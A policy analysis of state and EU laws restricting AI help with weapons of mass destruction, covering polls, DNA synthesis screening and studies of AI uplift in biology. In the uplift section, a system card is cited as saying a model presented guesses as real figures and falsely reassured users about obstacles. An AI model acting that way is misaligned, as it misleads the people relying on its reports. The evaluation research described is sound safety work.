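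The frameworks and transparency reports in California and New York are nearly identical, though *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes them as identical. A California framework must describe how the company "approaches" each topic, while a New York framework must describe "in detail" how the company "handles" it. New York has also set up an office within its Department of Financial Services that can write rules and consider further reporting requirements, so the state could become more demanding than California without a new statute.

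| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
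| Compulsory outside audit | No | No | Every year |

For weapons assistance, the relevant kind of "critical safety incident" that companies must report is "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk". If the man in the example got his troubleshooting advice but the police arrested him before he could hurt anyone, his case would not normally trigger a compulsory report. A separate duty to alert the authorities within 24 hours about an imminent danger to life also applies only to critical safety incidents. A company might call the police anyway, but the state could still fail to learn of the near misses that would teach it most about whether safeguards work.

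Employees are another possible source of information. California protects staff who assess or manage these risks if they report a specific and substantial danger to the public, and it requires large developers to give them an anonymous internal channel for reporting. Illinois has similar protections, but the final RAISE Act has none of its own.

Each state's attorney general can seek penalties from a large developer that fails to publish a required document, fails to report an incident, makes a false or misleading statement about its risks, or breaks its own framework. Statements made reasonably and in good faith are exempt. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but the penalty clauses in California and New York mention only large developers. California's maximum penalty per violation is about 0.2% of annual revenue for a company with just over $500 million in revenue. An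 earlier version of SB 53 would have allowed $10 million.

New York and Illinois expressly give private citizens no right to sue under their laws, and only the attorney general can seek the penalty under California's SB 53. But SB 53 leaves other legal remedies in place, so victims of an attack could still bring an ordinary negligence claim against a developer, whatever its framework contained.

### Who checks the plans

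Illinois is the first state to require a yearly independent audit of large frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. From 1 January 2028, an auditor with expertise in frontier-model safety must check whether the company has complied with the requirements on frameworks and transparency reports. The company and the auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

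An audit of this kind checks whether the company did what it was supposed to do. It might reveal that a developer skipped a biology test that its framework promised, but not necessarily that a test was too easy.

An earlier version of SB 53 also required audits starting in 2030, but the legislature removed that requirement. In September 2026, California enacted two laws about auditors. In his signing statement, Newsom also called on the federal government to adopt "robust, national regulations", according to MLex's *California enacts AI bills setting new standards for third-party audits* (2026).

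SB 813 creates a category of "independent verification organizations", auditors that the state recognises as competent to assess AI risks. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to set the criteria, which must cover technical skill and conflicts of interest. Developers do not have to hire one of these auditors or undergo an audit. *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, calls the scheme a "voluntary flexible framework". Developers have a modest incentive to take part, because an audit under a recognised standard is relevant evidence, though not decisive, if someone sues over harm from an AI system.

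AB 1405 requires the agency to set up a public register of auditors by 1 January 2029, and from that date only registered auditors may offer, sell or conduct the audits that the law covers (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). They may not negotiate for a job with a company while auditing it, and the public can report misconduct.

California has written rules for auditors of frontier developers before requiring any developer to be audited. Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told MLex (2026) that she expected 2027 to be "the year of the AI audit". She sees the two laws as preparation for compulsory audits.

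### Disclosure without a duty to reduce the risk

Americans for Responsible Innovation, the advocacy group that considers SB 53 inadequate as a national standard, objects that the law does not require developers to mitigate the risks they describe. The law's text supports this objection. A company must describe its approach to safeguards and follow that description, so a company that publishes a weak plan for preventing weapons assistance and follows it has complied. A company can also weaken a good plan if it publishes the change and a justification by the deadline.

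Making the plan binding may even encourage companies to be vague, since a company risks a penalty if it breaks a promise to withhold any model above a stated test score, but risks very little by promising to "consider appropriate measures." New York reduces this problem somewhat by requiring detail, and an Illinois auditor might at least draw attention to it.

One argument for requiring disclosure is that voluntary reporting fell short. The California Legislature found that the major developers had adopted frameworks voluntarily, but that not all reported consistently or in enough detail. A legal duty also stops a company from quietly abandoning the practice when a competitor releases a stronger model, and it gives employees, journalists and the attorney general a written promise to compare with the company's conduct. Disclosure also lets lawmakers who do not yet know which safeguards work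 collect evidence before making any compulsory. A safeguard fixed in a statute in 2025 might have been out of date a year later.

These are good reasons to require disclosure, but they do not answer the objection. Disclosure reduces weapons assistance only if someone acts on what a company publishes, and a weak plan may get little attention until after an attack. The legislature conceded that "collective safety will depend in part" on developers taking due care.

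The July text of the FRONTIER Act would set a stricter standard. It defines mitigation as "acceptable" if it ensures that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Federally licensed independent organisations would assess the largest developers against this standard. They would have to weigh benefits such as faster medical research against a small chance of mass death, but the definition includes no method for doing so.

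### The European duty to mitigate

The EU's AI Act does require developers to reduce the risk. Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" must assess and reduce that risk, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American states' threshold.

The Code of Practice turns this duty into a procedure. Signatories decide in advance what level of each risk they would accept, including CBRN risk, and test the model against it. They release the model only if they judge the risk acceptable. The company still sets the level, as it does in California, but it commits to stopping if the model exceeds it. Meta declined to sign the Code. Companies that don't sign are still bound by the Act and must show by other means that they comply.

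These obligations have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and providers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and require a provider to reduce a systemic risk. Since that date it has also been able to fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

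The Commission can also restrict a model's availability in the EU or have it withdrawn or recalled. California, New York and Illinois have not given any official the power to take a model off the market because it helps people make weapons.

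## Why do so few people publicly oppose these restrictions?

Almost nobody argues in public that an AI model should help people make biological or chemical weapons. Hardly anyone wants a mass poisoning, but that doesn't fully explain the lack of opposition, because many laws with popular aims have loud opponents who stand to lose money or freedom. Americans have fought for generations over gun laws, which also aim to prevent killing.

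### An issue with one side

In *Spatial Models of Party Competition* (1963), the political scientist Donald Stokes distinguished two kinds of political issue. He was criticising the economist Anthony Downs's theory that voters and parties sit along a single line, from government intervention in everything to intervention in nothing, and that each voter prefers the closest party. Stokes accepted that some disputes are about which policy to choose, and he called these position issues. Prohibition was one, since some Americans wanted to ban alcohol and others opposed a ban.

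On a valence issue, nearly all voters want the same outcome, and the parties compete over which of them can deliver it. The standard example is corruption, which no candidate supports but candidates often accuse each other of.

Weapons assistance fits this description, because a politician who defended it would win over no bloc of voters and would give an opponent an easy television advert. Joe Biden threatened his Senate colleagues with such an advert in the 1996 debate on bomb-making instructions, but 51 of them voted against him anyway, mostly to protect a larger bill. Politicians therefore have a strong reason to endorse the aim of these restrictions, but much less reason to accept a particular measure.

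Magyar, Wagner and Zur argue in *Party strategies* that valence and position can complement each other as accounts of how parties compete, though political scientists have often treated them as rivals. Both apply to this subject. People who all want to stop a chatbot from helping a poisoner can still take opposite positions on who should inspect it and who should pay for the inspection.

Stokes's term describes the agreement but doesn't explain it. Asking who would lose from a ban helps explain why weapons assistance has almost no defenders when guns have so many.

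### Nobody to speak for the other side

Biological and chemical weapons have no lawful users comparable to those of guns and explosives. American gun laws restrict something that millions of people lawfully own and companies sell for profit, and quarry firms and demolition crews use explosives in their work. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 forbid governments to develop, produce or stockpile biological and chemical weapons, and nearly every country has joined both treaties.

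American criminal law applies to individuals as well. A 1989 statute made it a crime to develop or possess biological agents for use as weapons, with a maximum sentence of life in prison (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *AI CEOs from OpenAI, Anthropic, and Microsoft set aside their rivalry*). After someone mailed biological material to senators and news outlets in 2001, Congress made it easier to prosecute people who hold dangerous agents, even without explicit proof that they meant to build a weapon. People who want to make these weapons can therefore hardly oppose restrictions in public, whether through a trade association or at a hearing.

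This explanation is a little weaker for nuclear and radiological weapons. Nine countries have nuclear weapons, and no treaty bans countries from having radiological ones. But a government with a nuclear arsenal has its own experts and wants to keep everyone else from acquiring their knowledge, so it has no reason to oppose restrictions on nuclear advice from public chatbots.

Ordinary users lose little as long as the restriction is narrow. Someone who uses a chatbot for recipes and homework could go for years without noticing it. Anthropic's first filter on Fable 5 was much broader, and the company later narrowed it. Biologists and chemists have more to lose, because they ask about pathogens and toxins for good reasons. But a virologist who keeps getting blocked has a complaint about the filter and no reason to defend weapons assistance. She also may not want to be known for thinking the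 rules on bioweapons are too strict.

People often suspect that whoever writes rules for AI will slip in their own politics. *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a survey of 1,202 adults by the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation, described a proposal to test AI programs before they could be used for decisions about things like loans, jobs and benefits. Of the five arguments presented against the proposal, the most persuasive was that federal officials would build their own bias, liberal or conservative, into the tests. It convinced 69% of respondents, including 73% of Republicans and 69% of Democrats. A rule against AI help with weapons gives people less reason to suspect political bias, because neither party gains anything when a chatbot refuses to explain how to spread a disease.

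The large developers could afford to fight these restrictions, but they already refuse weapons work, so the rules wouldn't forbid anything they sell. A company known for weapons assistance would mostly attract lawsuits. A ban on chatbots discussing medicine, by contrast, would threaten a large business, and the legislature proposing it could expect an expensive campaign against it.

Public opposition is probably rare more because the restrictions harm so few people than because a large majority supports them. People usually organise against a rule that places a heavy burden on a small group, but few bother when the burden is slight and widely shared. A narrow ban on weapons assistance barely affects most people, and those it affects most are planning a crime.

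### What the polls measure

Politicians could be silent on a subject even when the public is divided, and polls are the usual way to check whether it is. Several polls that mention AI and weapons come from groups that campaign for stricter rules, so their wording needs a close look.

Demand Progress, a progressive campaign group, had the Bullfinch Group survey 2,000 adults online on 6–11 September 2025. In one question, the pollster asked whether "in the next few years AI could be used in ways that are dangerous", giving as examples "developing biological, chemical, radioactive and/or nuclear weapons or blackmailing users". Demand Progress' *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025) reports that 63% said yes, 17% said no, and 20% were unsure. Someone worried only about blackmail could have answered yes, and people who agree that AI could be used dangerously can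 still disagree about what the government should do.

The same survey offered two views on lawsuits. The first, which got 59%, was that people harmed by an AI system's "misleading, illegal, or otherwise faulty recommendations" should be able to hold its developer or deployer liable. The second, which got 20%, was that Congress should protect AI companies from liability for unintended harm, "for instance helping someone build or use a biological or chemical weapon". No supporter of a liability shield would describe it that way. A fair version would have mentioned a benefit of the shield, such as sparing small companies from ruinous lawsuits, or left out the weapon.

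The survey also asked people to choose between faster AI progress with less government oversight and slower progress with more oversight. They preferred more oversight by 54% to 23%. This question was fairer and its result is more useful because it stated a drawback to each option, but it wasn't about weapons.

TIME reported on an AI Policy Institute poll of 1,040 Americans in late June 2024. The institute is a non-profit that, according to TIME, advocates "a more cautious path" in AI development. Respondents chose between "taking a careful controlled approach", which meant preventing the release of tools that terrorists and foreign adversaries could use against the United States, and "moving forward on AI as fast as possible" so that the country would be the first to get extremely powerful AI. The careful approach was chosen by 75% of both Democrats and Republicans. The wording probably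 raised that figure, since few people will tell a pollster that they prefer carelessness.

The AI Policy Institute asked about bioweapons more directly in an online survey of 1,007 likely voters on 10–11 June 2026. *AI Toplines* (2026) gives the full wording. One option was "no regulation", under which "all responsibility for illegal activity would fall on users of AI models". The other was "regulatory guardrails", under which companies would have to build in protection against the gravest dangers, such as people using AI "to create bioweapons" or AI escaping human control. Respondents preferred guardrails by 78% to 8%, with 82% of Democrats and 77% of Republicans in favour.

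The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) describes its survey's central questions as presenting regulation "with the counterargument attached". But the bioweapons question, unlike some others in the survey, contains no argument against guardrails. It doesn't mention cost, delay, or who would decide whether a safeguard was good enough. It also combines bioweapons with loss of human control, so a respondent who cared about only one of them had to choose both.

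| Question in the June 2026 survey | Argument against included? | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guardrails, including against bioweapons, rather than no regulation | No | 78% | 8% |
| Compulsory tests before release, including for misuse as a weapon | Yes | 71% | 13% |
| Government testing for help with bioweapons, nuclear attacks and other dangers | Yes | 59% | 23% |
| Safety standards shared with other countries, for risks including bioweapons | Yes | 55% | 26% |

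The questions covered different policies, so their wording can't explain all of the variation in opposition. For example, some people who want guardrails may distrust government testers or foreign partners. But opposition was higher each time the question named a specific policy and gave a reason to dislike it, and for two of the three policies it was about three times as high. A legislator with a real bill faces the same situation, because the bill sets out a specific policy and its opponents give reasons to dislike it.

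Polls by campaigners can still be informative. Democrats and Republicans read the same words, so slanted wording may inflate support in both parties without hiding a large gap between them. The gap on guardrails was five points. Republicans supported government testing more than Democrats did, by 65% to 56%, perhaps because a Republican administration would have run the tests. But a one-sided question can't show how many people would support a particular bill after hearing the case against it, or whether anyone would change their vote over it.

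The AI Policy Institute defends its method by noting that in 2023 it paid the polling company YouGov to repeat some of its questions, and the results were close. This is a good reason to trust its sample, but it doesn't show whether the wording affected the answers, because YouGov used the same wording.

YouGov's own *AI Usage* (2026) comes closest to a neutral poll on weapons assistance. It asked 1,082 adult US citizens on 1–5 April 2026 about a list of things an AI tool might do. Only 7% approved of a tool providing "instructions for making weapons", and 76% disapproved. The item covers every kind of weapon, including home-made guns, and people who object to AI help with making a gun would presumably object at least as much to help with making a chemical weapon.

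Other results from the YouGov survey make the 76% less remarkable. In the same survey, 73% disapproved of AI recommending how to vote, and 54% disapproved even of AI giving medical information without a definitive diagnosis. Chatbot companies provide medical information to many people and would presumably fight to keep doing so. A restriction can evidently still face opposition when most people disapprove of what it restricts, if companies have a product to defend.

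Neutral polls on AI regulation in general show more disagreement between the parties. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 1,320 adults from a randomly recruited panel in June and July 2026. It found that 68% thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, including 80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans. The difference was smaller in a May Fox News poll of 1,002 registered voters, where 83% of Democrats and 77% of Republicans put protecting the public ahead of promoting innovation (Balara, 2026, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*).

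The small party gap may have more to do with asking about safety than with asking about bioweapons. The AI Policy Institute's survey also found a gap of only two points on a question about a formal review of advanced models, which did not mention weapons.

The Maryland survey is the best evidence on whether people still support AI rules after hearing arguments against them. Between 59% and 69% of respondents found each of its five arguments against testing convincing, but 79% then favoured the proposal anyway. Steven Kull, who directs the Program for Public Consultation, concluded that Americans are "wary of government regulation" but more wary of unconstrained AI. The proposal did not concern weapons, but many people who support weapons rules probably have similar reservations.

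### DNA screening as a test

Few people lose anything from a ban on weapons assistance, so it's unsurprising that few oppose it. Opposition to synthesis screening would be less surprising, because checking orders and customers costs DNA makers money and can delay a laboratory's work. The companies and scientists affected are respectable and could easily complain.

On 4 June 2026 many of them instead joined the heads of the large AI companies in an open letter asking Congress to make screening compulsory and to require records of every order, so that investigators could trace a threat to its source. The Foundation for American Innovation, a conservative-leaning think tank, organised the letter with the nonpartisan Institute for Progress and published the text in *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). The National Security Commission on Emerging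 Biotechnology, which advises Congress, counted 69 signatories in its June newsletter (NSCEB (2026)), and more people signed later.

The letter's signatories included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI and Alexandr Wang of Meta, whose companies compete fiercely. Sayash Kapoor, a Princeton researcher and co-author of *AI Snake Oil* who is known for his scepticism about AI alarm, also signed. So did Aviya Skowron of EleutherAI, which publishes open models; the free-market economist Alex Tabarrok; and Tristan Harris, a well-known critic of technology companies. Ben Brooks, another signatory, called the group "unusual bedfellows", according to the Berkman Klein Center's *An Open Letter in Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2026).

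They could all sign because the letter didn't require them to agree about AI. It described the evidence on present-day risk as "genuinely mixed" and said that support for screening "does not depend on any particular view of AI". Scientists have known for more than two decades that someone could misuse mail-order DNA, so even a sceptic about AI had a reason to sign. The head of an AI company could also sign because he expected his own models to make the problem worse.

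Eight of the 69 signatories worked for DNA makers: Twist Bioscience, Ansa Biotechnologies and ATUM. One of them, James Diggans of Twist, also chairs the board of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, which DNA companies founded in 2009 to develop voluntary safeguards. Scientists who depend on synthetic DNA also signed, including David Baker, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for designing proteins.

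The letter supported efforts already under way in Congress. In early 2026 Tom Cotton, a Republican from Arkansas, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat from Minnesota, had introduced S. 3741, the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act. The bill would make sellers of synthetic DNA and RNA screen orders and customers, with exemptions for clearly harmless products. OpenAI publicly backed it. Josh Wentzel of the Foundation for American Innovation told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the idea was "bipartisan, concrete, achievable, and noncontroversial". In June the bill was still moving slowly through Congress.

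California acted faster. Assembly Bill 1864 (AB 1864) turned a screening framework that the federal government had issued as guidance in September 2024 into a requirement for anyone who makes or sells synthetic DNA in the state. Companies must check orders for worrying sequences, confirm that the customers behind such orders are legitimate, report suspicious orders and keep records. Makers of benchtop machines that produce DNA in a customer's own laboratory have similar duties.

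| Vote on AB 1864 | Ayes | Noes |
|---|---|---|
| Assembly Health Committee | 16 | 0 |
| Assembly Judiciary Committee | 12 | 0 |
| Assembly Appropriations Committee | 11 | 0 |
| Assembly floor | 78 | 0 |
| Senate Health Committee | 10 | 0 or 1 |

The votes come from *Gene synthesis equipment manufacturers and providers* (2026), the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis for a hearing on 23 June. It gives the Senate Health vote as 10–0 in one place and 10–1 in another. Under "Opposition", it lists "None received". The supporters included Anthropic, the California Medical Association and the state's branch of the American Nurses Association. Two AI safety groups, Encode AI and Secure AI Project, sponsored the bill. The committee's staff thought the bill probably did not unconstitutionally burden trade between states.

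Legislators spent little time on the bill. CalMatters' *AB 1864* (2026) lists 15 minutes of discussion in the Assembly Health Committee, one minute on the Senate floor and 47 seconds when the bill returned to the Assembly in August. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026. The final version allows penalties of up to $5,000 a day, five times the maximum in the June version, and requires companies to declare publicly that they comply.

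The lack of registered opposition to AB 1864 is weaker evidence of agreement than it seems. The committee counted only objections that arrived in time, and a company that dislikes the bill may decide that a public fight over bioweapons isn't worth it. The bill also contains little for likely opponents to object to. It does not regulate customers, and it explicitly excludes drug research, clinical testing and gene therapy. Many DNA makers already followed the federal framework, and even the final penalty is small for a large company.

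### The governor who vetoed screening

Five years earlier, Newsom had vetoed a similar bill. AB 70 would have required DNA makers either to belong to the International Gene Synthesis Consortium or to have the state's Department of Public Health verify that their screening was at least as strict. The legislature passed it in September 2021, and Newsom vetoed it on 5 October, according to BillTrack50's *CA AB70* (2020).

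In his veto message, which the Senate Judiciary analysis quotes, Newsom objected mainly on financial grounds and did not criticise screening. The department would have had to start charging companies before the programme existed and before the companies had to comply, which he called "not implementable". He thought the state should consider funding for a new programme in its annual budget. He also questioned whether "a patchwork of state and federal regulations on biosecurity" was the best way to handle an international problem.

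AB 1864 avoids the financial problem, because California doesn't verify anyone in advance. Companies declare that they comply, and the attorney general can sue those that don't. The patchwork objection still applies, perhaps with more force, because AB 1864 adopts the September 2024 version of the federal framework. If the federal government revises the framework, companies may have to follow two versions until the California legislature updates the law.

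Newsom signed it anyway, but by then more than the financing had changed. President Trump had rescinded the executive order behind the federal framework within hours of taking office in 2025, so California had less reason to wait for Washington. AI models had also become much better at biology, as the Judiciary Committee pointed out in its analysis. Any of these changes might have persuaded him. But California's legislators had passed AB 70 more than a year before ChatGPT was released, so their agreement on screening can't have come from alarm about chatbots.

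The veto also shows how a bill can fail even when no one opposes its aim. Newsom needed only a practical objection to one bill, which he could make without arguing that DNA makers should sell to anyone who asked and without seeming soft on bioweapons.

### Rules for somebody else

AI companies have an obvious motive for supporting DNA screening, because another industry has to do it. Improve the News' *AI CEOs Back DNA Rules to Limit AI-Aided Bioweapons Risk*, a digest of rival interpretations of the news, raises the possibility that the push for these rules is "a power grab by AI giants to crush competition".

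The part about competition doesn't fit this rule. A start-up that trains language models doesn't make DNA, so screening costs it nothing. If screening hurts any small companies, they will be small DNA makers, and larger ones that already screen will benefit. A company that pays staff to check orders can lose business to a cheaper rival that doesn't check, and a legal requirement removes the rival's advantage. The supporters of AB 1864 acknowledged this when they wrote that enforcement "levels the playing field for responsible firms". The DNA makers' signatures on the June letter are therefore good evidence that they can afford screening, but don't prove that they were acting only for the public good.

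The suspicion that AI companies are shifting the burden of preventing attacks onto DNA makers is harder to dismiss. If every DNA maker screens its orders, a dangerous answer from a chatbot is less likely to lead to an attack, and the chatbot's developer may face less pressure to prevent such answers. The AI company chiefs who signed the June letter asked nothing of their own companies in it.

OpenAI's later endorsements help test this suspicion. On 9 September, Chris Lehane, the company's chief global affairs officer, announced in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026) that it supported four California bills.

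| Bill | Who has to act | Does it bind OpenAI? |
|---|---|---|
| AB 1864 | Makers of synthetic DNA and synthesis machines | No |
| SB 813 | The state, and auditors who want its recognition | No, developers may choose whether to take part |
| AB 1405 | AI auditors | Only indirectly, through the auditors it hires |
| SB 1119 | Companies whose companion chatbots children and teenagers use | Yes, if ChatGPT counts as one |

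The suspicion that OpenAI only wants rules for other people looks reasonable on these four alone, but it doesn't fit the company's wider record. Of the four, only SB 1119 would put substantial new duties on a company like OpenAI, including age checks, risk assessments and independent audits, and it concerns children rather than weapons. But Lehane also lists earlier laws that OpenAI had supported, including SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the Illinois law, which requires yearly audits. All three apply to OpenAI and cover weapons assistance directly. Lehane also called for mandatory national rules.

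The September endorsements are less impressive because all four bills had already passed the legislature, so legislators could no longer ask OpenAI to accept tougher amendments in return for its support. OpenAI was not on the June list of AB 1864's supporters, although Altman had signed the open letter that same month. Lehane admitted that OpenAI had not endorsed some of the four bills before, and he attributed the change to "the recent jump in capabilities". That may well be true, but it was also easier for OpenAI to endorse the bills once they were finished.

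OpenAI also benefits from the laws that bind it. They mostly require planning, testing and reporting that it was already doing. Lehane hopes that the states will adopt similar rules and create "a de facto national baseline" for Congress to copy, which would spare the company from following dozens of different laws. As for crushing competition, he wants the strictest rules to cover only a "handful of well-resourced laboratories", and the state laws already put most of their duties on large developers. These rules would burden Google and Anthropic much more than a start-up.

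The suspicion is partly right. AI companies find it easiest to support rules that fall on others or that they can already meet, and OpenAI opposed SB 1047 in 2024, when the proposed duties were heavier. Commercial interest explains much of the difference between those positions. It doesn't explain why Kapoor or Tabarrok signed the June letter, since neither sells AI models or DNA. It also doesn't explain the biologists' support, since they will have to wait while someone checks their orders.

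## How much does AI help someone trying to make such a weapon?

In the largest laboratory trial so far, beginners using AI models completed a hard series of biology tasks about as often as beginners using only the internet. In a study of written and computer-based biology problems, beginners with models were more than three times as accurate as those without. Both studies used models from around mid-2025, and each side in the debate over restrictions can accurately cite one of them.

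### Two early studies

The first well-known trials, published in January 2024, found that AI helped little or not at all. The RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, randomly assigned 15 teams to plan a biological attack using either the internet alone or the internet and an AI model. According to Gupta and colleagues, expert judges found no significant difference in how workable the plans were. OpenAI tested 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students, giving some of them a version of GPT-4 with fewer safeguards. Those with GPT-4 scored slightly higher, but chance could explain the difference. RAND's models dated from the summer of 2023, so its result is a poor guide to what models can do now.

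### Written and computer-based problems

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave computer-based biology tasks to 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Ten had backgrounds in subjects such as English or philosophy, and they alternated between working with and without language models. The other 47 had scientific backgrounds and could program. Each of them usually did one long task, either with models or without. Everyone could search the internet, and the longest tasks allowed up to 13 hours.

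After statistical adjustment, models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%. The Virology Capabilities Test, one of the eight sets of problems, covers practical difficulties in laboratory work. To get a question right, a person has to pick every correct statement from a list and no incorrect ones, which keeps scores low. Novices with only the internet scored 5% on it, novices with models scored 28%, and expert virologists without models scored 22%. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and could not consult colleagues, so the comparison may overstate how well the novices did relative to them.

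On most of the tests, the best model working alone scored higher than the novices using models. On a test of general laboratory biology, for example, the best model scored 61% and the novices 42%. Novices who followed the models' suggestions more closely tended to do better, so some of the others had apparently rejected good advice.

The UK government's AI Security Institute found a similar effect when it asked non-experts to write a laboratory protocol, or step-by-step instructions. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, people with AI models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol compared with people using the internet alone (plausible range 2.8 to 7.9). The Institute also tested selected protocols in a laboratory to check its grading method.

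### What "4.16 times more accurate" means

Zhang and colleagues report that novices with models were 4.16 times more accurate, but the figure is a ratio of odds, which compare successes with failures. For example, a person who succeeds 5% of the time has 5 successes for every 95 failures. Multiplying the 5 by 4.16 gives 20.8 successes for every 95 failures, or a success rate of 20.8 ÷ 115.8, which is about 18%. That is 3.6 times the original rate, an increase of 13 percentage points.

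The same odds ratio has very different effects on people who start with different chances of success:

| Success rate without a model | Success rate with a model | Relative increase | Extra successes in 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 81% | 1.6-fold | About 3,100 |
| 5% | 18% | 3.6-fold | About 1,300 |
| 0.01% | 0.04% | 4.2-fold | About 3 |

The last row probably comes closest to describing an untrained person attempting a whole weapon, though the 0.01% is only an illustration. A campaigner could truthfully say that the model had quadrupled the chance of success, and a sceptic could reply that 9,996 attempts in 10,000 would still fail. A legislator would need to know how many people would try and how many each success would kill. If 10,000 people tried, the model would lead to three extra successes, which would be a catastrophe. If only ten tried, it would probably make no difference.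 None of the uplift studies estimates how many people would try.

### Work in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had little laboratory experience. From June to August 2025, the participants attended up to 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. They worked alone on five tasks, and the staff taught them only about safety. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to have the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet. The other 76 had only the internet, with AI tools blocked. The assessors did not know which group had produced each sample.

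Four people with models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, and so did five people without them (6.6%). Models seemed to help more with some individual parts. In the cell-growing task, 69% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55% of those without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. People with models also finished that task about six days earlier on average, and a larger share of them completed 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

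The trial is good evidence against the models having a very large effect in mid-2025, but it can't distinguish a modest effect from none. Active Site, which ran the trial, draws much the same conclusion in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them, but so few people in either group succeeded that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. When the researchers pooled all five tasks, they estimated that models raised success on a typical task 1.4-fold, with a plausible range from a reduction of about a quarter to a 2.6-fold increase.

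The usual explanation for the poor results is that beginners lacked tacit knowledge, which a chatbot cannot teach. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, tested this explanation by reviewing the participants' conversations with the models. They found that the models often gave wrong advice, such as recommending the wrong materials, and that models from 2026 were more accurate. Hong and colleagues noticed the same problem in one task, where people with models requested materials sooner but did not choose the right ones more often.

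A better model could prevent many of the failures if bad advice caused them, but it might not help much if the cause was clumsy technique. The new analysis makes the trial less reassuring about current models. However, it compares only the advice, and a beginner can still misunderstand or misapply a correct answer. Someone would have to repeat the trial to find out how much better beginners now do.

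Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that lab inexperience is a weak protection anyway, because some misuse would need only basic skills. They base this on their long experience of laboratory work. The trial partly supports them, since more than half of the people without AI taught themselves to grow cells, which the researchers had expected to be difficult. But almost everyone failed to complete the harder sequence, even with the materials and equipment provided, which suggests that inexperience does offer some protection.

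Other laboratory evidence is more limited. A pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, described in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), compared employees with no laboratory experience who had either an AI model or only the internet. Those with AI did better, but with ten participants the difference could easily have been chance. The AI Security Institute reports that novices in its studies succeeded at hard laboratory tasks with a model, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. But determined people may both use a model more and succeed more often. Active Site's trial found no clear link between how much people used models and whether they succeeded at growing cells.

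### People who already have training

A trained biologist knows which question to ask and can often tell when an answer is wrong. In April 2026, Anthropic published a trial of its Claude Mythos Preview model in which biologists with doctorates wrote plans for a complex biological task. Those with AI scored an average of 0.64 out of 1, compared with 0.37 for those with only the internet. The trial had 33 participants, and the judges considered none of the plans fully workable.

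Expert users can also notice a model's mistakes, which beginners tend to carry into later steps. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, a technical report released with the model in September, describes errors of scale, guesses presented as real figures, and a habit of reassuring users about obstacles until they challenged it. The biologists who tested the model gave it a median score of 2 out of 4, meaning it saved experts meaningful time and filled gaps in their knowledge of neighbouring fields. None gave it the top score, which meant help comparable to a world-leading specialist's.

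The same document reports a defensive exercise. Five biologists, each paired with a specialist in using language models, had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from an imaginary engineered disease. Two of the five teams had expertise in plant disease. They scored slightly higher, but the graders could not reliably tell which plans came from experts. Seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model, but the exercise could not test this because no team worked without one.

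SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found that an OpenAI model tested that summer scored higher than any human expert on each of four knowledge tests. It scored 68% on one of them, which asked about niche biology that only a handful of specialists could answer. SecureBio's own scientists thought the model gave "meaningful expert uplift" on dual-use tasks, though a person still had to supply judgement. Their assessment also had no comparison group.

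Evidence about experts matters because they start with a much better chance of success. In the table of odds above, the same help adds about a thousand times as many successes for someone who starts at 50% as for someone who starts at 0.01%. Experts are far fewer than beginners and have careers to lose, but a law written only with beginners in mind could miss the people models help most. No laboratory trial comparable to Active Site's seems to exist for trained biologists.

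### Models with and without safeguards

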